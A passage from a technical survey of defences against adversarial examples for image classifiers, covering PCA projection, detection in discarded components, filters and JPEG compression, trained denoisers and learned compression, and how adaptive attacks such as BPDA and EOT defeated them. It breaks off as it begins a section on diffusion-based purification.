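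Take an input with two features, x = (1, 0.1), and weights w = (1, 10). Each feature adds 1 to the score, which is 2, and the label stays correct while the score is positive. The distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

2 / √(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.20.

The shortest attack changes the input by about (−0.02, −0.20), almost entirely in the second feature. If the defender drops that feature and classifies with w = (1, 0), the score is 1 and the boundary lies 1.0 away. The classifier loses half of its evidence, but an attacker needs a change five times as large.

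An attacker who doesn't know about the projection still makes the change (−0.02, −0.20). The projection discards the second part, and the score falls only from 1 to 0.98. To flip the label this way, the attacker would have to enlarge the whole change about fifty times, to a length of 10. An attacker who knows about the projection moves the first feature from 1 to just below 0, a change of length 1.0. Testing with only the unaware attacker would therefore show a fiftyfold gain in robustness, when the real gain is fivefold.

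The aware attacker in this example loses none of the L2 budget, because an orthogonal projection doesn't shrink a change that lies within the directions it keeps. The gain comes from the smaller weights, so dropping the second feature would have gained nothing if the original classifier had given it no weight.

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a gentler version called anti-whitening. Whitening rescales the components to have equal variance, whereas anti-whitening exaggerates their differences by multiplying each coordinate by λᵢ^(c/2) for some positive c. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, setting c = 1 shrinks the second to 0.01. The second feature would then need a weight of 100 to contribute as much as before. It remains available, but SVM training penalises large weights and so discourages the classifier from relying on it. As c grows, the effect approaches that of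 dropping the low-variance components.

### Gains against unaware and aware attackers

The gap between the two attackers was also large in the MNIST experiments. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at a fixed L2 budget. The fully connected network had two hidden layers of 100 units each.

| Classifier | Attacker | L2 budget | No projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
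| Linear SVM, k = 80 | Unaware of the projection | 0.5 | 99% | 2% |
| Linear SVM, k = 80 | Aware, optimal attack | 0.5 | 99% | 20% |
| Fully connected, k = 40 | Aware, single gradient step | 1.0 | 41% | 17% |
| Fully connected, k = 40 | Aware, Carlini-Wagner attack | 1.0 | 65% | 30% |
| Fully connected, k = 40 | Aware, Carlini-Wagner attack | 1.5 | 90% | 64% |

Knowing about the projection made the attack on the SVM about ten times as successful. Even so, the projection raised the L2 change needed to make the SVM misclassify half of the test images from 0.16 to 0.95, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 90.6%. A stronger attack could not remove this gain, because the attack used is already optimal against a linear classifier.

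The fully connected network gained much less. To fool it 90% of the time, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a change of 1.5 without projection and 2.16 with projection, which is 44% more. Projection lowered clean accuracy from 97.5% to 96.7%. Anti-whitening with c = 2 did about as well as projection against the single-step attack at a budget of 1.0. It did somewhat better at 1.5, where 34% of attacks succeeded, compared with 39% for projection. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 97.3%.

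Bhagoji and colleagues repeated the SVM test on data from smartphone motion sensors, with 561 measurements of a person walking, sitting or lying down. With 70 components, the change needed for 90% misclassification rose from 0.65 to 0.93. They describe this as a doubling, but the increase is 43%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points, so the trade-off between robustness and accuracy was worse than on handwritten digits.

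Bhagoji and colleagues also acknowledged a more serious limit, that the projection brought only a marginal improvement for a convolutional network. Such networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, were already the best image classifiers. A list of 40 coordinates has no neighbouring pixels, and Bhagoji and colleagues suspected that PCA destroys some of the local detail the filters depend on.

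### A convolutional network as the baseline

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence and trained 26 versions of the same fully connected network on MNIST, keeping between 9 and all 784 components. They ran a targeted white-box attack on each network and measured the average L2 change needed to fool it. The network that kept 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring nearly three times as large a change as the one that kept all 784. Networks with fewer than 25 components lost accuracy, while those with more reached at least 97%.

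They then compared these results with those of ordinary convolutional networks. Almost any undefended convolutional network was harder to fool than the best of the projected networks, and such a network was also more accurate, at 99.5%. Replacing the fully connected network with a convolutional one would therefore have improved both robustness and accuracy more than adding PCA did.

This comparison changes both the architecture and the projection, so Carlini and Wagner also tested projection with the architecture held fixed. They projected each digit onto the top components and then mapped the result back to a 28 by 28 picture, which is slightly blurred but keeps the original pixel layout. A convolutional network trained on these pictures reached 99% accuracy when they kept at least 25 components, but it was no more robust than one trained on the originals.

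The result fits the argument about large weights if convolutional networks already rely less on low-variance components, which the experiment did not measure. It fits less well with the idea that adversarial examples depend on those components, because the attacks on the projected networks worked entirely within the top components.

### Detecting attacks in the discarded components

Defenders can also use PCA to detect attacks. If natural images vary little along the last principal components but adversarial images vary more, a defender could leave the classifier unchanged and reject any image with unusual values in those components.

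Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, whitened each image by dividing its coordinate along each principal component by that component's standard deviation. On natural images, the resulting coordinates should all be of similar size. The detector's score was the variance of the later coordinates, starting at the 700th for MNIST and the 2,500th for CIFAR-10. They evaluated the detector by the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. Against the fast gradient sign method, this probability was 100% on both datasets. Against a slower attack with many small steps, it was 100% on MNIST and 92.8% on CIFAR-10.

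They also tried to defeat it themselves by adding a penalty to the attack that kept the score within one standard deviation of the average for clean images. Under this restriction, the attack produced no adversarial digits and failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Every fast gradient sign image of a digit in the study scored more than 10 billion standard deviations above the average for clean digits, which suggests a problem. Carlini and Wagner traced these scores to the way MNIST was made. Its creators centred smaller pictures of digits in a 28 by 28 frame, which left the border almost always black. The last 74 principal components consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. They also make up most of the components the detector examined.

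Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation, which is practically zero for the components that capture border pixels, so even the faintest grey in a border pixel produces an enormous score. Existing attacks had changed border pixels because nothing discouraged it, but an attacker who knows this can leave them alone. Carlini and Wagner restricted their attack to the top k components, so that every later coordinate kept its natural value, and the detector missed the resulting images. Hendrycks and Gimpel had searched among all images, penalising suspicious ones, and found almost nothing, whereas this attack searched only among images that could not look suspicious to the detector. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later used the same principle in their reparameterisation attack on cleaning steps.

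Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, and concluded that the method works only on MNIST. However, *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) reports a clear separation along the least significant components for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and none along the major ones. The choice of attack may explain the disagreement. The 2022 paper's argument for separation assumes that every perturbation uses its full budget, while the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works and so leaves a fainter trace. Either way, the reported separation is for attacks that are not designed to evade detection.

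The same is true of a later detector for larger images. In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) applied PCA to each image separately, treating its rows of pixels as the data points, so an ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide has 224 components. They rebuilt each picture from fewer and fewer components and recorded when the classifier's label changed and how confident it was at that point. These measurements fell into different ranges for clean and adversarial images. A detector trained on one combination of network and attack was right 93.36% of the time across the others.

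Jere and colleagues tested three networks and three attacks, with 100 adversarial images for each pairing. The attacks had full access to the classifier but were designed only to change its label, not to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner call this a zero-knowledge test, and the MNIST detector had also passed a test of this kind.

### Does vulnerability grow with dimension?

The original motivation for reducing the dimension came from the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many tiny changes add up. That argument assumed that weights keep their size as the number of inputs grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that in practice they don't. Before training, standard software draws the weights at random with a variance of about 1/d, where d is the number of inputs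 to a unit, so that the output stays at a sensible scale. A typical weight then has size 1/√d, and the largest shift an L-infinity attacker can cause in a linear score is

ε · Σ|wᵢ| ≈ ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d.

The vulnerability still grows, but in proportion to the square root of the input dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this holds at the start of training for a wide class of deep networks, almost regardless of how their layers are arranged. A 256×256 image has 64 times as many values as a 32×32 one, so a newly initialised network that takes the larger image should be eight times as sensitive to the same change per pixel.

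To see whether training removes the effect, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels square by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters on each size. After standard training, clean accuracy didn't depend on image size, but vulnerability still rose with √d. Adversarial training with PGD flattened the rise and, at high strength, removed it. The networks then had about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels. The attacks in these tests were very small, limited to 0.08% of the brightness range, or about a fortieth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

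Undoing the enlargement loses nothing because copied pixels carry no new information, but the extra pixels in real photographs can carry useful information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues assembled about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 classes at 256 pixels square and compared adversarial training on the originals and on shrunken versions. Training on the originals gave a much better trade-off, so for these photographs it was better to keep the extra dimensions than to discard them.

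The square-root law also gives less support to PCA than it seems to, because it describes a network that reads d pixels, and PCA still lets the attacker change all of them. The most extreme projection keeps only one component. If that component weights all 784 pixels of a digit equally, each weight must be 1/√784, or 1/28, for the component to have length 1. An attacker who raises every pixel by ε then moves the one remaining coordinate by 784 · ε/28 = 28ε, which is ε√d. The small changes still add up, even though the classifier sees only one number. They do less damage only if natural images vary widely along that component, so that the classifier can give it a small weight. The number of components matters less than how much images vary along the ones the classifier uses.

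### Data that fill only part of the space

Melamed and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer whose training examples all lie in a flat subspace, as if every image were an exact combination of a few components. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a multiple of the training inputs. Those inputs have no part that points out of the subspace, so the weights in directions the data don't use keep their random starting values.

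Natural images never reveal these leftover weights, but an attacker can use them. Suppose the input has d dimensions, the data leave ℓ of them unused, and a fraction a of the hidden units is active. Melamed and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

√(a·ℓ / 2d).

If the data filled 80 of 784 dimensions and half of the units were active, the bound would be 0.47. A small step out of the data's subspace could then change the output by nearly half the length of the step, although no such step makes a picture look more like another class. Under further assumptions, a single direction provably flips the label of every correctly classified input, and only the length of the change depends on the image.

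The proof of this last result requires far more unused directions than hidden units. With ℓ unused directions, m hidden units and input dimension d, the condition is ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most three hidden units for inputs the size of MNIST digits. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a technical limitation of their proof, and they observed similar behaviour in experiments with deeper networks. Real images also don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. Still, projection completely removes the kind of vulnerability the theory identifies, because a classifier that never receives the unused directions can't respond to them.

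Two simpler methods give much of this benefit. One is to start from smaller random weights, which makes the leftover weights smaller. The other is weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training on the data restores the weights that matter for classification, while those in unused directions keep shrinking. If each step removes 0.01% of a weight, less than 1% of it remains after 50,000 steps.

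Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights on MNIST digits projected onto 32 components, attacking 200 images with PGD. Smaller initial weights increased the change needed to flip a label, both when the attack was confined to the directions the digits didn't use and when it was unrestricted. They made almost no difference when the attack was confined to the 32 dimensions that contained the digits. Projection has the same limit, since it can remove the directions that natural images don't use, but an attacker can still move the image along the directions that distinguish one class from another, as Carlini and Wagner did.

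### Simplifying the features inside a network

A defender can also reduce the variation in a network's internal features (the values its layers compute from the image), as in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018). A set of features has low rank if combinations of a few directions account for all of it, much as a few principal components account for most of a set of digits.

How far a defender can simplify features depends on the task. In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) applied PCA inside networks that learn a single class, such as the digit 8, and flag everything else as unfamiliar. Their method describes the features at each position in the image with a single number, then keeps only a few patterns across positions. It can discard this much because the network has to represent only one class. Combined with adversarial training,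 the method improved robustness across eight attacks, five datasets and seven detection networks. Lo and colleagues caution that an image classifier has to retain information about many classes, so reducing features this heavily may harm its accuracy.

A milder method has produced gains in image classification. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, started from networks that had already gone through adversarial training and changed them without further training. They ran the training images through the network and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature channel, the set of values that one filter produces. They then inserted a rule before every activation function, the step at which a network applies a nonlinear operation to its features:

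- If a value lies within α·σ of the channel's mean, replace it with μ.
- Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

The same α applies throughout the network, and the defender searches for the value that gives the best robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Amini and colleagues reason that values close to the mean are the most common and so carry the least information. By their argument, the network can work without small variations in these values, and removing the variations stops an attacker from using them.

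Applied to the leading models on RobustBench, the rule raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all four settings they highlight, with clean accuracy almost unchanged:

| Dataset and norm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 59.56% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 84.97% | 87.28% |

CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The gains are 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points, and adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the robustness in every row. But these were the strongest published models at the time, and adding the rule takes almost no extra work.

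The exact size of the gains is open to some doubt. Like rounding, the rule has a zero gradient wherever it flattens values, and its output jumps when a value leaves the flat zone. Amini and colleagues added the rule only after training because a zero gradient would stop the network from learning, and it can stall an attacker in the same way.

One of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients, which gives some protection against mistaking a stalled attack for a robust model. But AutoAttack is not adapted to the defence it tests. BPDA with the identity as the stand-in would be a more direct test. A two-point gain is small enough that a modestly better attack could erase it, even if the underlying adversarial training held up.

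## Cleaning the image with filters, compression and trained denoisers

Unlike PCA, which reduces the number of values the classifier receives, a cleaning step keeps the image at full size and is meant to remove the perturbation. Since no filter can reliably separate a perturbation from fine detail, cleaning usually removes some of both. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), which proposes one such step, calls the resulting loss of accuracy on clean images the biggest obstacle for defences of this kind.

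### Blurring

A 3 by 3 mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours. This greatly weakens fine, alternating patterns. For example, if a perturbation raises and lowers pixels by ε in a chessboard pattern, every 3 by 3 block holds five changes of one sign and four of the other, so the filter shrinks the change to ε/9.

Carlini and Wagner tested the filter on MNIST with attacks that were not designed to evade it. It corrected 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples, in which the wrong label scores only slightly higher than any other. The attacks could still get past the filter by aiming for more confident errors, but this required changing the image three times as much.

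An attacker who knows about the filter doesn't need to make a larger change to the image. Averaging over a 3 by 3 block is a convolution with nine fixed weights of 1/9, so the filter and the classifier together are a network with one more convolutional layer. When Carlini and Wagner attacked this longer network, the average change they needed was no larger than without the blur. The filter largely removes a chessboard pattern but barely alters a broad patch in which every pixel rises by ε, and the gradient through the filter steers the attacker towards smooth patterns like this patch.

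### Fewer brightness levels and median filters

Xu, Evans and Qi proposed two slightly more elaborate filters in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). The first reduces the bit depth, which means rounding each value to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels:

p(x) = round((2ᵇ − 1)·x) / (2ᵇ − 1).

Rounding pixel values to fewer bits is meant to erase small changes to many pixels. One bit makes every pixel in an image of a digit black or white, while three bits allow eight levels for each colour value.

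The second is a median filter, which sorts the values in a small window and keeps the middle one. A pixel whose value is far from its neighbours' won't be the middle value, so the filter removes large changes to a few pixels, which rounding leaves in place. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.43% to 99.33% with one-bit rounding and to 99.28% with a 2 by 2 median filter.

The filters restored the correct label for 84% to 100% of adversarial examples from two early attacks when the attackers didn't account for the filters. A follow-up paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), tested median filters on the stronger Carlini-Wagner attacks. It attributes much of the filters' success to the attacks' goal of changing the image as little as possible. A filter can easily correct the label of an image that has only just crossed into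 the wrong class, but an attacker can change the image further.

Xu, Evans and Qi also combined the filters into a detector. It runs the classifier on the original image, the rounded image and the median-filtered image, and compares the three lists of probabilities. If any two lists differ by more than a set threshold, it rejects the image. Against the early attacks, the detector was 99.74% accurate on a test set that was half clean and half adversarial.

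He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the filters and the detector with full knowledge of both. They made the median filter part of the network, so that the gradient passed through it. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they ran the attack from many random starting points and checked after each step whether the rounded image fooled the classifier. The attack succeeded on every image in every setting in the table below, which gives the average L2 change needed.

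| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 by 2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector combining both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter gave practically no protection, and a larger one made matters worse. With a 5 by 5 window, an average change of 0.61 was enough to fool the network on MNIST, less than half of what the undefended network required. Rounding appeared to help more, though the changes needed on CIFAR-10 were still invisible.

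Some of the apparent gain from rounding probably comes from a weak attack. To get past the detector, an image must be misclassified before rounding and produce nearly the same probabilities after it. Unless the top two classes are nearly tied, the rounded image is then misclassified too, so the image also defeats rounding alone. Attacking rounding alone should therefore never require a larger change than attacking the detector. On CIFAR-10, however, it took a change of 0.945, compared with 0.601 for the detector, so the attack on rounding must have missed smaller changes that would have worked.

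Rounding also probably protects less than it seems to. Three-bit levels are 1/7, or about 0.143, apart. If pixel values are spread evenly and an attacker shifts each one by 8/255, about 22% of them cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.143. The average shift is then 0.22 × 0.143, or about 0.031, the same as the original 8/255. Rounding concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels without reducing its total effect on a linear score.

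### Why weak defences don't add up

The two squeezing filters were paired because each covers a kind of change that the other misses. He et al. used them to test whether several weak defences can make a strong one. On MNIST, fooling the combined detector required a change 23% larger than fooling rounding alone, but on CIFAR-10 combining the filters brought no gain. The detector treats a high disagreement score as suspicious, yet the adversarial CIFAR-10 images had a lower average score than ordinary photographs, 0.168 against 0.225.

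He and colleagues tested two further combinations. The first joined a network that recognises all ten digits with a set of specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. Its proposers expected that no perturbation could fool all the relevant networks at once. The attack minimised the sum of those networks' losses. It made them agree on a wrong digit with high confidence every time, with an average perturbation of 3.87, compared with 3.65 for fooling a single network with similar confidence.

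The other combination used three detectors of adversarial examples that separate teams had developed independently, and it rejected an image if any of them flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the change needed for a successful attack rose from 0.11 for an undefended network to 0.18, which was still invisible.

Adversarial examples can transfer between defences as they do between networks, and He and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the small gains. Images built to evade only one of the three detectors, which examined the classifier's inner layers, also evaded the second 51% of the time and the third 92% of the time. An attacker who targets all three needs only one image that they all miss, and there are evidently many. Combining defences would help if one caught the changes that fool another. Feature squeezing was designed to do this, but its filters were chosen to complement each other against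 existing attacks, and a new attack didn't have to make purely one kind of change or the other.

### JPEG compression

JPEG, the common photo format, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It usually rounds the fine patterns most heavily, because people notice them least. To use JPEG as a defence, the system compresses and decompresses each incoming image before classifying it.

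In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues tested JPEG compression as a defence on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Compression lowered the network's clean accuracy from about 81% to 70%. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the defended network classified 65.68% of images correctly when the attacker ignored the compression. Accuracy fell to 5.19% under BPDA with a trained stand-in for JPEG, and to 0.26% when the attacker replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation and ran PGD for 400 steps.

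Even against an attacker who knew nothing of the defence, the protection from compression depended on the classifier. Räber and colleagues repeated the test with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With the same compression and the same budget, it kept only 36.86% accuracy against this attacker.

*Keep It Real* shows that earlier work by some of the same researchers gave a misleading impression that compressing an image many times makes the defence stronger. In the table below, the defence compresses each image 50 times, and the attacker computes gradients through a varying number of rounds, with a budget of 8/255.

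| Rounds in the attacker's gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 50 | 67.92% |
| 25 | 65.74% |
| 10 | 58.76% |
| 5 | 43.56% |
| 1 | 7.10% |

A single round of JPEG left 5.50% accuracy, so the other 49 rounds added less than two percentage points of protection and mainly spoiled the gradient. Räber and colleagues confirmed this by making attack images using the gradient through 25 rounds of JPEG, then giving them to the undefended network. Its accuracy fell only from 80.64% to 78.94%, so the attack had produced hardly any adversarial examples for the defence to clean.

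### Discarded pixels and borrowed patches

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, looked for ways to clean images that would be harder to reverse. Their baselines were JPEG compression, rounding to three bits and random cropping. The cropping method cuts thirty 90 by 90 pixel squares from a 224 by 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the predictions. They then added two more transformations.

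Total variation minimisation throws away a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest. Let M be a mask with a 1 for each pixel kept and a 0 for each pixel dropped. The rebuilt image z minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ·TV(z),

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term keeps z close to the input x at the surviving pixels. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns, so the second term favours smooth pictures. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.03. A faint speckle adds a lot of variation while doing little to explain the surviving pixels, so the solution tends to leave it out.

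Quilting rebuilds the picture without using any of the input's own pixels. The defender collects a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean training images. For each part of the incoming picture, the system uses either the most similar clean patch or a random one of the ten most similar, then joins the chosen patches along seams that hide the edges. The idea is that a picture made entirely of clean patches cannot contain the perturbation.

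Guo and colleagues first tested a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, which classifies 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Their attacker knew the network's weights but not the defence. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded nearly every time. Cropping restored accuracy to between 40% and 60%, and total variation minimisation and quilting restored it to between 30% and 40%. Training the network on transformed images improved the results, and the best version stopped 60% of attacks by an attacker who knew the network and 90% of attacks designed against a different network.

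According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), total variation minimisation is slow because it solves an optimisation problem for every input, and quilting lowers accuracy on clean images.

Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of their two main transformations to randomness and non-differentiability. EOT handles the randomness and BPDA the non-differentiability. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT against random cropping, BPDA with the identity against rounding and JPEG, and both together against total variation minimisation and quilting. They chose the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues had considered, with an L2 norm about 1% of the image's. The strongest defences had kept more than 60% accuracy at that size, but the new attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen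 label every time.

Quilting failed even though no altered pixel reaches the classifier, because the attacker's pixels still determine which clean patches the system picks. A small change can make a different patch the nearest match, and with thousands of patches to influence, the attacker can assemble a misleading picture entirely from clean parts. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner add that the defence may hold up better against an attacker who lacks full details of the quilting process.

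### Trained denoisers

A fixed filter applies the same rule to every picture. A denoising autoencoder learns what clean pictures look like. It is a network, D, that squeezes a noisy image into a compact internal description and expands it back to full size. Training adds noise η to clean images and minimises the squared error of the reconstruction:

min over φ of E[ ‖D(x + η) − x‖₂² ],

where φ stands for the network's weights and E is the average over images and noise. The noise can be random, or it can consist of perturbations from known attacks. In both cases the autoencoder learns to remove the kind of noise it was shown, and the loss says nothing about perturbations designed against D itself.

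In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014), Gu and Rigazio used autoencoders to remove much of the adversarial noise made for the original classifier. But when they stacked an autoencoder and the classifier and attacked the two as one network, they found new adversarial examples with even smaller perturbations, which meant the combined network was easier to fool than the classifier alone.

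An autoencoder can make the classifier behind it easier to attack if it enlarges input changes in some direction. If it doubles them, an attacker can produce a given change in the classifier's input with a perturbation half the size needed without the autoencoder. Low reconstruction error on ordinary noise doesn't rule out such directions. Gu and Rigazio therefore proposed training the whole network with a penalty on how strongly each layer reacts to changes in its input.

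A trained denoiser also takes less work to attack than JPEG compression or image quilting. It consists of ordinary network layers, so PGD can run through it unchanged, whereas the attacker has to replace the other two with a differentiable approximation.

Later denoisers were designed to be harder to attack. Meng and Chen's MagNet (2017) trains autoencoders on clean images only, so that it doesn't depend on examples of any particular attack. It rejects an image if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly, or if the classifier's output changes too much after reconstruction. It runs the remaining images through an autoencoder before classifying them. Meng and Chen assumed that the autoencoder's weights were secret, and suggested choosing at random from a collection of autoencoders. They didn't claim security against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

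Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet later that year under this weaker assumption. They trained their own autoencoders and built images that fooled all of them. These images also fooled the defender's secret autoencoders, with only slightly larger changes than it takes to fool an undefended network.

The high-level representation guided denoiser, by Liao, Liang and colleagues (2018), changes the training loss. A denoiser that minimises pixel error can leave a faint residue, and the classifier's layers may amplify the residue until it alters the label. The guided denoiser instead minimises the difference in the classifier's own features:

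‖F(D(x′)) − F(x)‖₁,

where x′ is an adversarial image, x is the clean original and F gives the values in one of the classifier's last layers. This trains the denoiser to remove whatever would have affected the classifier most. The method won the defence track of a 2017 competition in which the attacks could not adapt to each defence.

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used existing methods, without modification, to attack the guided denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0%, as it did for pixel deflection, the other defence they studied. The guided denoiser's training loss depended on the classifier, but the adversarial images it was trained on came from attacks on classifiers without a denoiser in front.

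### Denoising inside the network

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019) moved the cleaning step into the classifier. They noticed that perturbations too faint to see in an image cause obvious noise in the network's internal features, with strong responses in irrelevant parts of the image, so they inserted denoising blocks between the layers.

Their main version uses non-local means, which replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

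yᵢ = Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ)·xⱼ / Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The weight w is large when the features at positions i and j are similar. Averaging therefore reinforces repeated structure, such as fur or brickwork, and reduces isolated noise. The block passes the result through a small trained layer and adds it back to the original features, so the network can recover detail lost in the averaging.

Xie and colleagues trained the entire network, including its denoising blocks, on PGD examples. The main difference from the guided denoiser is that the training attacks go through the cleaning step and keep adapting to it. On ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, the network kept 55.7% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier method, and 42.6% under 2,000 steps. The attacks aimed at randomly chosen labels, so these figures would be lower in an untargeted test.

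The denoising blocks account for only a small part of that improvement. The same network with the same adversarial training but no denoising blocks scored about three percentage points lower under both attacks. Most of the advance over earlier work came from doing adversarial training well on ImageNet, which takes a lot of computing power. Three points is still a meaningful gain, and the blocks did not reduce clean accuracy relative to the adversarially trained baseline. But the result is little evidence of how denoising would affect a classifier with ordinary training.

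### Learned compression and realistic detail

The most elaborate compressors are neural networks trained to encode an image in few bits and reconstruct it. Räber and colleagues asked whether the realism of the reconstruction affects how well compression works as a defence. Some compressors are trained to match the original pixel by pixel, which tends to produce blur. Others are also trained to make the result look natural, and they fill in lost detail with plausible substitutes, so the leaves of a tree may look sharp without matching those in the photograph.

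The invented detail could help by keeping the image similar to those the classifier was trained on and by overwriting the perturbation. To isolate its effect, Räber and colleagues used two compressors with adjustable realism, MRIC and CRDR. They also compared Hyperprior, a conventional learned compressor, with HiFiC, a realistic one. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks, most of which used ten steps.

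| Compressor | Clean | Unaware attacker | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 0.24% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 56.84% | 6.65% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80% | 49.44% | 12.20% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.06% | 57.38% | 21.10% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 8.60% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 21.18% |

Realistic versions did better in every pair. They also substantially reduce clean accuracy from the roughly 81% that the same classifier reaches without compression. CRDR made classification about four times slower.

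Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides genuine robustness and that gradient masking doesn't explain the result. Their own longer attacks make the first claim look weaker than the table suggests. They ran PGD through CRDR on 5,000 images with more and more steps, again at 8/255:

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 2.42% | 8.86% |
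| 200 | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 1.52% | 6.46% |

Ten steps were far too few, and the accuracy of the realistic version was still falling at 400. Its lead over the less realistic version shrank from about 16 percentage points to 5. The remaining lead isn't simply due to better clean accuracy, since the realistic version kept 10% of its clean accuracy after 400 steps and the other version kept 3%. At the smaller budget of 4/255, they kept 31% and 17%.

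The main evidence against gradient masking comes from two tests. First, accuracy under the 400-step attack fell to 1.30% when the budget was doubled to 16/255, as it should if the attack works, while Hyperprior's accuracy stayed at about 78%. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, its accuracy hardly changed, which showed that the gradient had been useless to the attack. Doubling the budget rules out the complete masking seen in Hyperprior but not partial masking, because an attack with a poor gradient may still succeed when the budget is large enough.

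The second test measured how rough the loss is around an attacked image. The spread was 0.334 for low realism and 0.316 for high realism, so higher realism doesn't make the loss rougher. Both values are about six times the 0.054 measured for the classifier alone, which means the compressor makes the attacker's search harder at either setting.

Two other findings suggest some gradient masking. Attacking the high-realism version with gradients from a less realistic setting reduced accuracy to 21.18%, compared with 24.32% using its own gradients. If the exact gradient were a good guide to the loss, it should have produced the stronger attack. When the defence applied CRDR several times, the best attack computed its gradient through fewer rounds than the defence used. Repeated JPEG showed the same pattern more strongly. *Keep It Real* acknowledges in an appendix that CRDR still shows some gradient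 masking that standard PGD doesn't fully overcome.

A third apparent sign of masking is misleading because the attacks compared ran for different numbers of steps. At 16/255, BPDA with a trained stand-in reduced the realistic CRDR to 7.98%, while PGD with the true gradient reduced it only to 13.93%. Räber and colleagues take this as a sign of masking at large budgets, but BPDA ran for 100 steps and PGD for ten. With 100 steps, PGD reduced it to 2.54%, making it the stronger attack.

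The study therefore doesn't settle how much of the remaining accuracy is real. All the attacks aimed at the classifier used a cross-entropy loss and relied on gradients. An attack with a logit-based loss and a query-based attack would be natural next tests.

Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of eleven leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, all already hardened by adversarial training. CRDR lowered the accuracy of every model, both on clean images and under attack at all three budgets. For instance, the accuracy of one of the best models under PGD at 8/255 fell from 49.42% to 41.66%. They suggest that compression may discard features the hardened models had learned to rely on.

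## Purification with diffusion models

Purification means cleaning an image, usually with a generative model, before classifying it. Diffusion models take the idea behind realistic compressors such as CRDR further by covering much of an image's fine detail with noise and then regenerating that detail.

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise. Its developers take a clean image, add Gaussian noise of a randomly chosen strength, and train the network to predict that noise by minimising

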